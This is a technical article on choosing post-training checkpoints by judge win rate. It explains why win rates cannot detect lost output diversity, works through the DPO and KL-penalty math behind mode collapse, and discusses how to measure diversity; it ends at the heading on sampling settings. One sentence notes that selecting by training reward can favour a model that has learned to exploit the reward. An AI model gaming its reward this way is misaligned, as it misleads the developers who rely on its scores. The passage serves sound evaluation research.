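# Diversity and coverage checks alongside judge win rates in language model post-training

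## How judge win rates are used to choose a checkpoint

Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. In pretraining, a developer trains a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting base model continues any text it receives but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

Post-training usually runs in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example answers. In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to the pairs and then trains the language model to score well on it, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs directly. Many developers add a further stage of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the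 model attempts problems and an automatic check or a scoring model rewards the attempts. Preference tuning and RL often include a KL penalty, which discourages the model's answer probabilities from moving away from those of the starting model. The penalty is weighted by a number β, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the starting model.

During a training run, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. At the end, the developer chooses one to release or to use as the starting point for the next stage. A common way to choose is to have another language model, the judge, compare each checkpoint's answers with those of a fixed reference, and to measure how often the checkpoint wins.

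### Sampling, diversity and coverage

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 80 and 20 percent at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 94 and 6 percent at temperature 0.5. Near temperature zero, the software picks only the most likely token, so the model gives the same answer every time (greedy decoding).

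Suppose a user gives a model the same prompt for a short story sixteen times. Diversity is how much the sixteen stories differ from one another, whereas coverage is how much of a stated target they include. If an editor wants comedy, horror, romance and crime, coverage is the number of those genres that appear. Sixteen horror stories with different plots and narrators would be diverse but cover only one genre. Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates its probability on a few kinds of answer. For example, fourteen of the sixteen stories might be about a widowed lighthouse keeper who finds a letter, even though any one of them could be good.

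### A judged comparison, step by step

The developer sets aside a list of prompts that the training data do not contain, and picks an anchor, the fixed model or set of answers against which the tested checkpoint will compete. Each side supplies one answer to each prompt. A program shuffles the order of the two answers, since judge models tend to favour an answer for its position, and passes both to the judge together with the prompt. The judge returns a verdict. The win rate is the average of the verdicts:

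win rate = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N

Here N is the number of prompts, and v is 1 where the judge prefers the tested model's answer and 0 where it prefers the anchor's. Some developers count ties separately. A win rate of 50 percent means the judge prefers each model's answer equally often. With 250 prompts and a win rate near 50 percent, the standard error from sampling is about three percentage points.

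TRL, Hugging Face's open-source post-training library, has offered this procedure ready-made. The library includes more than 75 post-training methods, according to *TRL v1.0* (2026), Hugging Face's announcement of version 1.0. Its judge components take a list of prompts and a pair of answers for each. In the example in Hugging Face's *Judges*, the first prompt asks for the capital of France, with Paris and Lyon as the answers, and the second asks for the biggest planet in the solar system, with Saturn and Jupiter as the answers. The output is 0 for Paris and 1 for Jupiter, the positions of the better answers counted from zero.

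Hugging Face's *WinRateCallback* describes a callback, a piece of code that the training program runs at set moments, that calculates a win rate at each evaluation step. It generates answers to the prompts in the evaluation dataset, has a judge compare them with an anchor model's answers, and writes the result to the training log as "eval_win_rate". By default, it shuffles the order of the two answers in each pair. A developer can limit the number of prompts or use a "soft" judge, which returns a probability of winning instead of a verdict. The default anchor is the trainer's reference model if it has one, and otherwise the model before training. In a DPO run, the reference model is normally the model from which the run started, so the win rate measures improvement since the start of that stage. The usage example imports the callback from the library's experimental section, and the general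 list in Hugging Face's *Callbacks* does not include it.

A win rate is hard to interpret without its anchor, its prompts and its rule for ties. The choice of anchor changes the number a great deal. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) put Meta's Llama 2 70B through repeated rounds of DPO on answers that the model itself had generated and scored. With GPT-4 as judge, the model from the last round won 47.7 percent of comparisons against its immediate predecessor and lost 12.5 percent. It won 62.5 percent against the plain SFT model, and 20.44 percent against GPT-4 Turbo on a different and larger set of prompts. The first two comparisons had many ties, partly because Yuan and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and counted a tie whenever GPT-4's two verdicts disagreed.

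### Why developers do not rely on validation loss

In most machine learning, researchers can choose a checkpoint by validation loss, the training objective computed on held-out data. This takes little compute because it needs no generated answers or judge. Under DPO, validation loss is a poor guide because it can improve while the win rate falls.

For a prompt with a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, the DPO loss is

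loss = −log σ( β · [ log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B)) ] )

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ the probability under the reference model, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls whenever A gains on B relative to the starting point. Nothing in the formula refers to any third answer.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, trace part of the problem to the data. DPO usually trains on a fixed file of answer pairs, which the model being trained may rarely produce. An update can improve the model's ranking of those pairs while moving probability onto bad answers outside the file. To see how large the effect can be, suppose there are three possible answers, the judge always prefers A to B and B to C, and the data contain only the pair A and B.

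| Answer | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| A (preferred in the pair) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B (rejected in the pair) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| C (absent from the data) | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Answer A was less likely than answer B and is now twice as likely. With β at 0.1, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.635. But the model now gives the worst answer 70 percent of the time, and its win rate against its earlier version is 28.5 percent, counting identical answers as half a win.

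Drawing new answers from the current model throughout training would not fully fix this, Zhang and Ranganath argue, because the loss would still measure how well the preferences implied by the model's probabilities predict the labels on the pairs. A model can get better at predicting which of two answers a judge will prefer without writing answers that win more often. Zhang and Ranganath plot win rate against DPO loss for many possible models in a small constructed setting, and find pairs of models where the one with the lower loss also has the lower win rate.

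For DPO and related methods, they advise choosing checkpoints by win rate. They also hold the stronger view that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data alone can justify.

RLHF's objective is itself a form of win rate with a KL penalty, but the theory did not predict which runs would do best when Zhang and Ranganath used RLHF to train Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, on a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They varied β, the weight of the KL penalty. The win rate over the starting model was 70.5 percent at a β of 0.001, 63.9 percent at 0.01, 69.4 percent at 0.1 and 54.6 percent at 1. Because the results are so uneven, a developer has to generate answers and compare them.

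### What developers report doing

The clearest published cases of choosing a checkpoint by win rate date from 2024. Yuan and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and used Anthropic's Claude 2 to compare each checkpoint's answers on 253 validation prompts with those of the previous checkpoint. They used the results for early stopping, though each comparison tested only the latest 200 steps. In describing the procedure, they don't specify how far the win rate had to fall to end a run.

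*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a similar routine with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, and specifies that training stops when the win rate, averaged over ordinary prompts and prompts with a length limit, goes down. The ordinary validation set has 253 examples, so a drop of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

Later papers rely less on a single score. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes the data and intermediate checkpoints of its Olmo models along with the final weights. Its paper *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports sweeps over SFT and DPO training settings, followed by a test of the finished models on an "unseen" evaluation suite from Tülu 3, an earlier post-training project.

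*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes checkpoint selection for the next generation of models in more detail. For the SFT stage of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the team trained with four candidate learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours on evaluation, merging and confirmation. They shortlisted checkpoints by their scores on an evaluation suite and tested each with a set of qualitative "vibe-test" questions. The final SFT model was a weighted average of two checkpoints from runs with different learning rates. For DPO, they varied the learning rate and the amount of data, found that stopping early mattered for performance, and used the same two kinds of test.

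The Olmo 3 suite includes a judged win rate, AlpacaEval, as one test among many. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, this score rose at every stage, from 43.9 after SFT to 50.6 after DPO and 52.1 after RL. A developer who tracked only AlpacaEval would have missed drops in two other scores. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 94.4 to 92.4 with DPO, then rose to 95.1 with RL. Accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 69.6 to 74.6 with DPO, then fell to 71.6 with RL.

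In their description of SFT and DPO checkpoint selection, Ettinger and colleagues do not explain how they weighed the scores against one another or what counted as passing the vibe tests. They also name no measure of diversity there, although the suite already samples 32 answers to each AIME problem and ten to each problem in several coding sets. They list exact match and pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, as the metrics for those tests.

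They extended their longest RL run, on the 32-billion-parameter model, from 750 steps to 2,300. They stopped because they lacked the computing power to continue, although performance was still rising.

*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes three common ways to choose a checkpoint in RL: take the one with the best training reward, the one with the best reward on held-out problems, or the last one. Using training reward takes no extra compute but can favour a model that has learned to exploit the reward. Held-out evaluation takes a lot of compute, and the last checkpoint is not guaranteed to be a good one. The paper's method scores each checkpoint by its recent rewards on the problems where the model was least certain. In trials on models of a billion parameters or fewer, the methods' results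 were often within each other's margins of error.

Two papers from June 2026 choose checkpoints using held-out data. *InfoMem* measures validation accuracy every two steps of a 120-step run and selects the checkpoint with the highest accuracy, or the earlier one if there is a tie. *PragReST* uses the same judge that supplies the training reward, but applies it to held-out questions. Using held-out questions guards against selecting a checkpoint for memorised answers, but any fault in the judge's scoring affects both training and selection.

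Xu, Li and Salas (2026), in *Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking*, try to make checkpoint selection less sensitive to noise in judged comparisons. They studied models that answer questions about images. A judge scored each checkpoint separately, then ranked answers from four to six checkpoints side by side, then compared the closest rivals in pairs. Across repeated subsamples of about 2,400 test cases, comparing checkpoints with each other identified the same best one much more consistently than scoring them separately. Consistency was 0.38 for separate scores, 0.82 for joint ranking and 0.89 for the final pairwise step. Each test case has only one response per checkpoint, so the procedure doesn't measure how much a checkpoint's answers to the same question would vary.

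Other developers have chosen checkpoints against their headline metric. *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a model that compresses context for coding agents. It reports that SFT loss diverged from usefulness and that the last five checkpoints scored almost alike. The developers released the checkpoint from step 2,000 because it was the only one that passed four tests on real workloads, and they warn that anyone repeating the published comparison would pick step 2,200. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes adapting the DeepSeek-V4 models. Its developers judged checkpoints from a stage before SFT partly by their performance after SFT.

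*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) comes closest to a coverage check. It used answer length and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, to choose which SFT checkpoint of a 30-billion-parameter model should go on to RL. To test the choice, it started RL from the checkpoints after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the data. The runs from 1 and 16 eventually broke down, so the checkpoint after 16 passes was a worse starting point than the one after 8, even though its pass@1 was higher. This is a single comparison on problems with checkable answers, and pass@1 is not a judge's win rate. Whether a judge's win rate can mislead in the same way, or is enough by itself for deciding when to stop a post-training run, depends first on what it can measure.

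## Why a win rate cannot register a loss of variety

The judge compares only one answer from each model at a time, so two models with very different ranges of answers can have the same win rate.

### The win rate as an average

Take one prompt, x, and one possible answer to it, y. Let w(x, y) be the chance that the judge prefers y to an answer drawn from the anchor:

w(x, y) = Σ q(y₀ | x) · P(judge prefers y to y₀)

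The sum runs over the anchor's possible answers, and q(y₀ | x) is the probability that the anchor gives the answer y₀. The tested model gives answer y with probability p(y | x), so its expected win rate is

win rate = average over prompts of Σ p(y | x) · w(x, y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers to the prompt. For a given judge and anchor, each w(x, y) is a fixed number. It does not depend on how often the tested model gives that answer, or on what else the model can say. The formula is therefore linear in p. If a developer sent a random half of all requests to one model and the rest to another, the combined win rate would lie exactly halfway between the two models' own win rates.

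Suppose a prompt has four possible answers and each beats the anchor 70 percent of the time. A model that gives all four equally often scores 70 percent, and so does a model that gives only one of them. If one answer's win rate rises to 71 percent, a model that always gives that answer scores 71 percent, while a model that gives all four equally often scores 70.25 percent.

That gap of 0.75 points is far smaller than the standard error with 250 prompts. Using more prompts, or judging sixteen answers to each prompt one at a time, would make the estimate more precise without changing what it estimates. With enough data, the evaluation would rank the model with only one answer higher.

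When a model's answers to a prompt become less varied, its win rate rises if the model has dropped its worse answers, falls if it has settled on a poor one, and stays the same if all the answers were equally good. A judge that reads one prompt at a time also cannot detect repetition across prompts, such as a model setting every story in the same lighthouse.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a measurement as blind to a failure if it gives the same readings during the failure as in normal operation, and no other measurement in use detects the failure. Bajaj, an independent researcher, calls the blindness structural if nothing computed from the available signals could reveal the failure, and incidental if a suitable measurement exists but nobody has deployed it. Verdicts on single answers cannot reveal lost variety, however a developer averages them. But the developer can also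 draw several answers to each prompt from the model and compare them, so the win rate's blindness to lost variety is incidental by Bajaj's definition.

Bajaj cites Pandey's study of AI agents, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. These figures are taken from Bajaj's account, not the study itself, and they concern accuracy in deployed systems rather than a judge's win rate during training. But accuracy, like a win rate, is an average over single answers, so both can stay steady while variety falls.

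### What Zhang and Ranganath's theorem assumes

The strongest defence of win rate as the right measure is a theorem by Zhang and Ranganath. They set two conditions that any model score based only on preference data should satisfy.

Preference-consistency applies to the simplest case, in which there is one prompt and the model and the anchor each give one fixed answer to it. It requires the score to rise whenever the judge becomes more likely to prefer the model's answer. Without this condition, a model could score well while giving only answers that people dislike.

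Prevalence-consistency requires that if a model behaves like model 1 a fraction a of the time and like model 2 the rest of the time, its score must be a times the score of model 1 plus (1 − a) times the score of model 2. Zhang and Ranganath require the same of mixtures of prompts and mixtures of anchors. The requirement is meant to weight each preference by how often the comparison would arise.

The conclusion follows quickly. Any model's distribution is a mixture of models that each give a single answer, and the same is true of anchors. Prevalence-consistency therefore reduces every score to a weighted average of the simplest cases, and preference-consistency fixes the score in those. The only scores left have the form

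score = average over prompts, model answers and anchor answers of h(P(judge prefers y to y₀))

where h is any strictly increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate. Other choices of h count some differences in preference more heavily than others, but none of them makes the score sensitive to variety, since the formula remains an average over single answers.

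A win rate cannot register a loss of variety because it is linear, and prevalence-consistency requires that linearity. Suppose two models each give one fixed answer, and the two answers differ. Neither model has any diversity, but a half-and-half mixture of them does. The mixture's diversity is therefore not the average of theirs, so every reasonable measure of diversity violates prevalence-consistency. Any score that adds a bonus for variety to the win rate violates it too. The theorem excludes such scores by assumption, so it does not show that they are worthless.

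Zhang and Ranganath justify the condition by arguing that a score without it would weight preferences by something other than the model's actual behaviour. That is a good objection to measuring a model on a fixed file of answers it rarely gives, but a weaker one to a separate diversity figure, which does not reweight the preferences.

A developer who wants variety does have to justify it. A label on a pair of answers carries no information about whether sixteen users should receive sixteen different stories, so the justification has to come from somewhere else, such as knowledge of what users do with the answers. The theorem covers only what preference data can justify and does not rule out other grounds.

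### How training turns small preferences into large ones

A win rate does not measure variety, and training against a preference-based reward tends to remove variety rather than leave it unchanged. Two answers seldom receive exactly the same reward, and any difference trains the model to favor the higher-scoring one.

Without a KL penalty, nothing limits the shift. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the example of three answers, two that people like almost equally and one that they strongly dislike. An ideal model might give the two good answers about equally often, but a model that maximizes reward gives the slightly better one every time. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) makes the same point about RL on tasks with checkable answers, where training on reward alone favors putting all the probability on the highest-reward response.

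With a KL penalty of weight β, the model that best satisfies the objective has a known form:

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y) / β)

Here p₀ is the starting model and R is the reward. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF. Suppose the starting model gives two answers, A and B, equally often, and raters slightly prefer A, choosing it in 55 percent of comparisons. RLHF usually fits its reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the difference between two rewards equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. The reward gap is then log(55/45), or about 0.2. Dividing this gap by β and taking the exponential gives the odds of A over B in the optimum, (55/45) raised to the power 1/β.

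| β | Share of A | Share of B | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 50.3% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% | 51.9% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% | 52.4% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | about 1 in 520 million | 52.5% |

At a β of 0.05, answer B has fallen from half of the model's output to less than 2 percent. The win rate has gained 2.4 points, which is less than the standard error of an evaluation with 250 prompts. A model could lose nearly all of the variety between the two answers without a reliable change in the win rate used to choose the checkpoint.

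The effect of a given β depends on the reward. If the reward is the win rate over the starting model instead of a Bradley–Terry score, A scores 0.525 and B 0.475, a gap of only 0.05. At a β of 0.1, A's share is then 62 percent, compared with 88 percent under the Bradley–Terry score. Two developers who both report a β of 0.1 may therefore be applying very different amounts of optimization pressure.

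Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, apply the formula to disagreement among people. The optimal model gives each answer with probability proportional to the starting model's probability times s^(1/β), where s is the share of raters who prefer that answer. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so the exponent is usually between 10 and 100. With a β of 0.1 and raters split 80 to 20, a model that starts with both answers equally likely ends up giving the minority's answer about once in a million responses.

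Raters may split because they hold different views (on how to reduce income inequality, for example), because they have no preference (between two synonyms, for example), or because they were careless. The same split gives the same optimum whatever its cause, but the model loses different things in each case. Slocum and colleagues also worry about problem-solving, and give the example of a geometry problem that can be solved only with coordinates, although raters favour synthetic proofs 60 to 40. If the starting model used each method half the time, ten attempts would almost certainly include coordinates. At a β of 0.1, the formula reduces the share of attempts using coordinates to 1.7 percent, and ten attempts would include them about one time in six.

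They found this kind of narrowing in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, after training it with DPO for 5,000 steps on a public preference dataset. When they asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member, the stories often shared the doctor's name, and two of the printed examples feature a Dr. Amelia tending to her father. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but also produced many strings that were not words. Their method splits the KL penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model close to its starting point and one that keeps its answers spread out, so a developer can set the spread independently. At one setting, leaving aside the starting model's own leanings, the optimal model reproduces the raters' split instead of magnifying it.

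Slocum and colleagues got better results at other settings, however. They favour a compromise between proportional answers and ordinary preference tuning, because quality starts to fall as the spread of answers grows. They suggest noise in the data as one possible reason. Raters disagree on 37 percent of the pairs in the dataset they used, and much of that disagreement may be random error. Where it is, exaggerating the majority's choice removes mistakes, much as taking a vote would. This is a serious argument for accepting some loss of variety, but the win rate can't be used to tell when it applies, because a rater who made a mistake and a rater with a different taste leave the same label.

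### Equal rewards

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, generalize the calculation to any reward. Under the usual KL penalty, the odds between two answers in the optimum are

log [p*(y₁) / p*(y₂)] = log [p₀(y₁) / p₀(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)] / β

If the starting model gives two answers equally often, a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001 make the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this β as commonly used. When they trained small simulated models, a weak penalty (small β) concentrated the output on the highest-reward answer. A strong penalty kept more of the good answers but also left more probability on bad ones.

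If two answers have the same reward, as two correct solutions to a mathematics problem usually do, the last term is zero and the optimum keeps the starting model's ratio between them. A solution that the starting model gave fifteen times as often as another remains fifteen times as likely, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they want every good answer to have a high probability. The optimum fails to add variety here, but it keeps all the variety that the starting model had among correct answers. The word "collapse" in their title covers both equal and unequal rewards, but only unequal rewards narrow the choice among good answers.

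Between these cases, β determines how much extra reward a rarer answer needs to become as likely as a familiar one. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, a familiar answer had a reward of 0.75, and an answer about seven times rarer in the starting model had a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the two become equally likely at a β of about 0.13. As predicted, the simulated optimum switched from favoring the familiar answer to favoring the rarer one between 0.15 and 0.10. GX-Chen and colleagues use the same equation to design a remedy, which raises the rewards of good but rare answers just enough that all answers above a quality threshold become equally likely in the optimum.

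The conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes the narrowing to the objective itself, whatever algorithm a developer uses to optimize it. That is right about the optimum, but a real run can stop well short of it. Zhang and Ranganath's RLHF models won less often than the formula predicted. The tables and ratios above show only which way training pushes a model and where it would end up, so they cannot replace measuring an actual checkpoint.

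The route to the optimum can also cost variety that the optimum would have kept. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a simplified model that raises its expected reward by small steps, without a KL penalty. They find that the log of the ratio between two answers changes at the rate

p(y₁) · a(y₁) − p(y₂) · a(y₂)

where a is the advantage, an answer's reward minus the model's current average reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 30 and 20 percent, and wrong answers make up the other half. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. The more common one gets an update of 0.15 and the other 0.10, so the gap between them widens although they are equally good.

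Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, but their equation supports a more limited conclusion for equally good answers. As wrong answers become rare, the advantage of the correct ones shrinks towards zero and the drift slows. It would stop if only equally good answers remained. In a two-dimensional grid task with several equally good end points, they found that a policy trained with GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, put most of its probability on one end point, even with a bonus for exploration. Dividing each reward by the frequency of its outcome recovered all the end points. The task involved no language model, but it shows that a policy can lose outcomes that earn the same reward as the one it favours.

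### What a KL penalty guarantees

Some researchers reply that a KL penalty already prevents mode collapse. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) offer a proof in an appendix to *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, a paper on models that check mathematical reasoning. The optimum multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by an exponential, which is never zero. Every answer that was possible at the start therefore stays possible, and they conclude that the model cannot collapse onto a few answers.

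The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion requires more than that an answer remain possible. In the 80 to 20 example, the minority's answer is still possible if its probability is one in a million, but a user who asks sixteen times will almost certainly not see it. Juneja and colleagues themselves observe that the optimum concentrates near the highest-reward answers as the penalty's weight approaches zero.

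The KL penalty for losing variety is also small. If a model gives four answers equally often and then drops three of them, the KL divergence is log 4, or about 1.39. At a β of 0.1, the penalty is about 0.14 units of reward. A penalty large enough to protect variety would also hold back the improvements the developer wants, because it applies to every change in the probabilities, not just the loss of good answers.

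Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of his post-training course that developers have moved to a KL penalty with a small fixed coefficient β, or to no penalty at all. The open-source library open-instruct uses a β of 0.05. Among recipes for agents that use tools, he lists GLM-5, the Kimi models from K2 to K3 and his own group's TMax as having no KL penalty. He also notes that RL trains on the model's own samples, and that in the experiments he cites it tended to find the high-reward solutions closest to the starting model even without a penalty. Staying close limits how much a model forgets, but the log 4 calculation shows that a model can lose variety without moving far from where it started.

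### A reason for variety within the win-rate view

A developer who cares about nothing except win rate still has a reason to look at variety before the last stage of training. It comes from another of Zhang and Ranganath's theorems, about SFT on preferred answers. In this method, the developer draws pairs of answers from a model, has a judge choose the better answer in each pair, and trains the model on the winners. If the training fits the winners perfectly, then

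win rate over the starting model = 0.5 + 2 × variance

The variance measures how much the model's answers to a prompt differ in their average win rate against the starting model's own answers, and it is then averaged over prompts. Suppose half of the answers have a win rate of 0.3 and half have a win rate of 0.7. Each rate is 0.2 from the mean of 0.5, so the variance is 0.04, and the model trained on the winners has a win rate of 0.58. If all the answers are equally preferred, the variance is zero and training on the winners gains nothing.

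Repeating the method brings smaller gains because each round leaves fewer of the worse answers to replace. After the first round, the better answers make up 70 percent of the output. A second round would produce a model that beats its predecessor 56.7 percent of the time, and a third round would produce one that does so 53.7 percent of the time. The win rate from any single round also has a ceiling of 66.7 percent. A round would reach it if the judge could rank a very large number of distinct answers without ties or doubt, because the answers' average win rates would then be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

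Zhang and Ranganath extend the result to other ways of filtering answers. The gain then depends on how closely an answer's chance of passing the filter follows the judge's preference, and a stricter filter can achieve a larger gain. They therefore advise collecting answers that differ more in how much people prefer them before sending them to be labelled.

This theorem gives a developer a reason to keep variety in a checkpoint that will start another round, since the judge has nothing to choose between if the model produces only one answer. It does not justify variety for its own sake. Sixteen different stories that readers like equally have zero variance in preference, so by this theorem they are worth no more than one story repeated sixteen times. In the three-round example, the answers that disappeared were worse ones. Someone who believes that most lost variety was error can accept the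 theorem without changing their mind.

### Comparisons that can reward variety

The argument so far assumes a fixed anchor and a judge that reads one answer from each side. If either assumption changes, variety can help a model win.

A judge's preferences can form a cycle, such as always preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No answer is then best, and a model that always gives one answer loses every time to a model that always gives the answer the judge prefers to it. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore trains a model in a game against an opponent that is also trained to win. At the equilibrium, where neither side can improve by changing only its own answers, both give each answer a third of the time. The paper also considers three groups of raters of nearly equal size, each with a different favourite answer. Reward maximization chooses one answer for everybody, while the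 equilibrium gives all three almost equally often.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the equilibrium must be a mixture of answers when no answer is preferred by a majority over each of the others, and cites evidence of circular preferences in human data. But if one answer beats every other by even 51 to 49, always giving that answer is an equilibrium of the game without a KL penalty. The game therefore preserves variety only where the majority's preferences are circular.

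Zhang and Ranganath include these games in their framework as a form of win-rate optimization. Playing such a game in training does not correct the measurement used to choose a checkpoint, however, because a checkpoint evaluation normally holds the anchor fixed. Against an anchor that always gives A, a model that always gives C wins every time, while the balanced mixture wins half the time. Against an anchor that mixes all three evenly, every model scores 50 percent.

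A more direct change is to show the judge several answers from each model together. With two answers per side, the score becomes an average over pairs of the model's answers, so it depends on products such as p(y₁) · p(y₂) and is no longer linear in the model's distribution. A judge that prefers two different plots to the same plot twice can then favour the more varied model. Zhang and Ranganath's theorem would still hold, with sets of answers in place of single answers. However, the preference labels would have to compare sets, and ordinary preference data compare single answers. Asking for five story ideas in one prompt also lets the judge see repetition, but it does not show whether five users who each ask for one idea would receive the same one.

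## Choosing the prompts, samples and settings for the measurement

When a diversity score is computed from several answers to the same prompt, each drawn in a separate request, it depends on the prompts, the number of answers and the sampling settings as well as on the model. A developer who fixes these choices before the run cannot later pick the ones that make a preferred checkpoint look better.

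### Which prompts to use

If the developer reuses the win-rate prompts, the win rate and the diversity score cover the same requests. But a benchmark built to compare answers may contain few prompts for which users want variety, and its prompts may overlap with the training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured diversity in 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. They also searched the post-training data for 13-token sequences from the test sets. Matches covered at most 2 percent of the test text for nine sets, but 7 to 30 percent for the other six, which include WildBench, a judged benchmark. A model that has memorized an answer will vary less on that prompt than on a new one. In this study, tasks with more overlap showed similar patterns to tasks with little overlap, but a developer can avoid the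 risk of memorized answers by writing new prompts.

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that two large diversity benchmarks, NoveltyBench and Infinity-Chat, contain only open-ended prompts. A developer who used only these benchmarks would not notice if a model started giving varied answers to factual questions.

Jain and colleagues sort prompts into eight categories by what a user would consider a meaningful difference between two answers. Three broader classes are enough for choosing a checkpoint.

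| Class | Example prompts | Useful variety |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country; the number of divisors of 196 | None in the answer, though methods of solving a problem may differ |
| Many good answers | Any Spanish-speaking country; a riddle; a roll of an imaginary die | Different correct answers, ideas or plots |
| People disagree | How to reduce income inequality | Different views, including those of minorities |

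The third class needs its own score because preference tuning can exaggerate a majority, as the 80 to 20 example showed. It also needs a measure of coverage, since sixteen very different essays can all defend the same policy. Jain and colleagues' category for advice and opinions does not exactly match this class. Its example prompt asks for a good Mother's Day gift, which few would call a disputed matter, so the prompt belongs with those that have many good answers.

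To test their categories, Jain and colleagues asked 22 people to label 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers as the same or different. Half of the annotators saw the definition for the relevant category and half saw only a general one. The two groups' majority labels correlated at 0.90, so the categories largely match what people notice unprompted. The study was small and left out mathematics problems. "Different" was hardest to define for creative writing, where variety matters most. Agreement among annotators was 74 percent there, compared with 99 percent on questions with one right answer.

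### Per-prompt and across-prompt diversity

Per-prompt diversity is variation among several answers to the same prompt. A developer can measure across-prompt diversity by taking one answer to each prompt and comparing those answers. Either kind of diversity can fall without the other falling.

Suppose a developer has 500 story prompts, and the model can write sixteen different plots for each. After training, it writes only one plot per prompt, but a different one for each prompt. Per-prompt diversity is now at its minimum, yet a sample with one story per prompt still contains 500 plots. If training instead leaves the model with the same sixteen plots for every prompt, sixteen answers to one prompt can still all differ, but the 500 prompts together produce at most sixteen plots.

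Losing per-prompt diversity affects a user who asks for another idea, or many users who ask the same thing, while losing across-prompt diversity affects someone who reads or collects a lot of the model's output. According to Karouzos and colleagues, RLHF reduced both kinds of diversity in the experiments in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk and colleagues, 2023). Across-prompt scores also depend on how much the prompts differ, so they are comparable only between models that answered the same prompts.

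### How many answers to draw

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt, and most of their tasks had 500 prompts. Other studies have drawn 10 or 32 answers per prompt. Many diversity scores change with the number of answers even when the model stays the same. For example, if a model chooses each story's genre at random from ten equally likely genres, 10 stories will cover about 6.5 genres on average, while 32 stories will cover about 9.7.

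| Answers drawn | Expected number of genres | Genres per answer | Chance that two answers differ in genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.4 | 0.86 | 90% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 0.65 | 90% |
| 16 | 8.1 | 0.51 | 90% |
| 32 | 9.7 | 0.30 | 90% |

The number of distinct genres rises with sample size, while the number of genres per answer falls. Only the average over pairs of answers has the same expected value at every sample size. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) first counted distinct programs among those that ran without errors. Models produced different numbers of working programs, which distorted the comparison, so they switched to an average over pairs.

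The Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of dissimilar items in a sample, grows with sample size. In tests on three image collections, *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) found it still rising at 20,000 images, the largest sample for which the exact calculation was feasible. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) found that the score needs a larger sample to level off when the similarity measure gives more weight to small differences. Vendi Scores from samples of different sizes are therefore not comparable. If one model has 32 answers per prompt and another has 16, the developer can score random subsets of 16 from the larger set.

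Sixteen answers can show heavy repetition but not that a rare answer has disappeared. An answer with a 5 percent probability appears at least once in sixteen draws 56 percent of the time, and one with a 1 percent probability appears 15 percent of the time.

### Sampling settings

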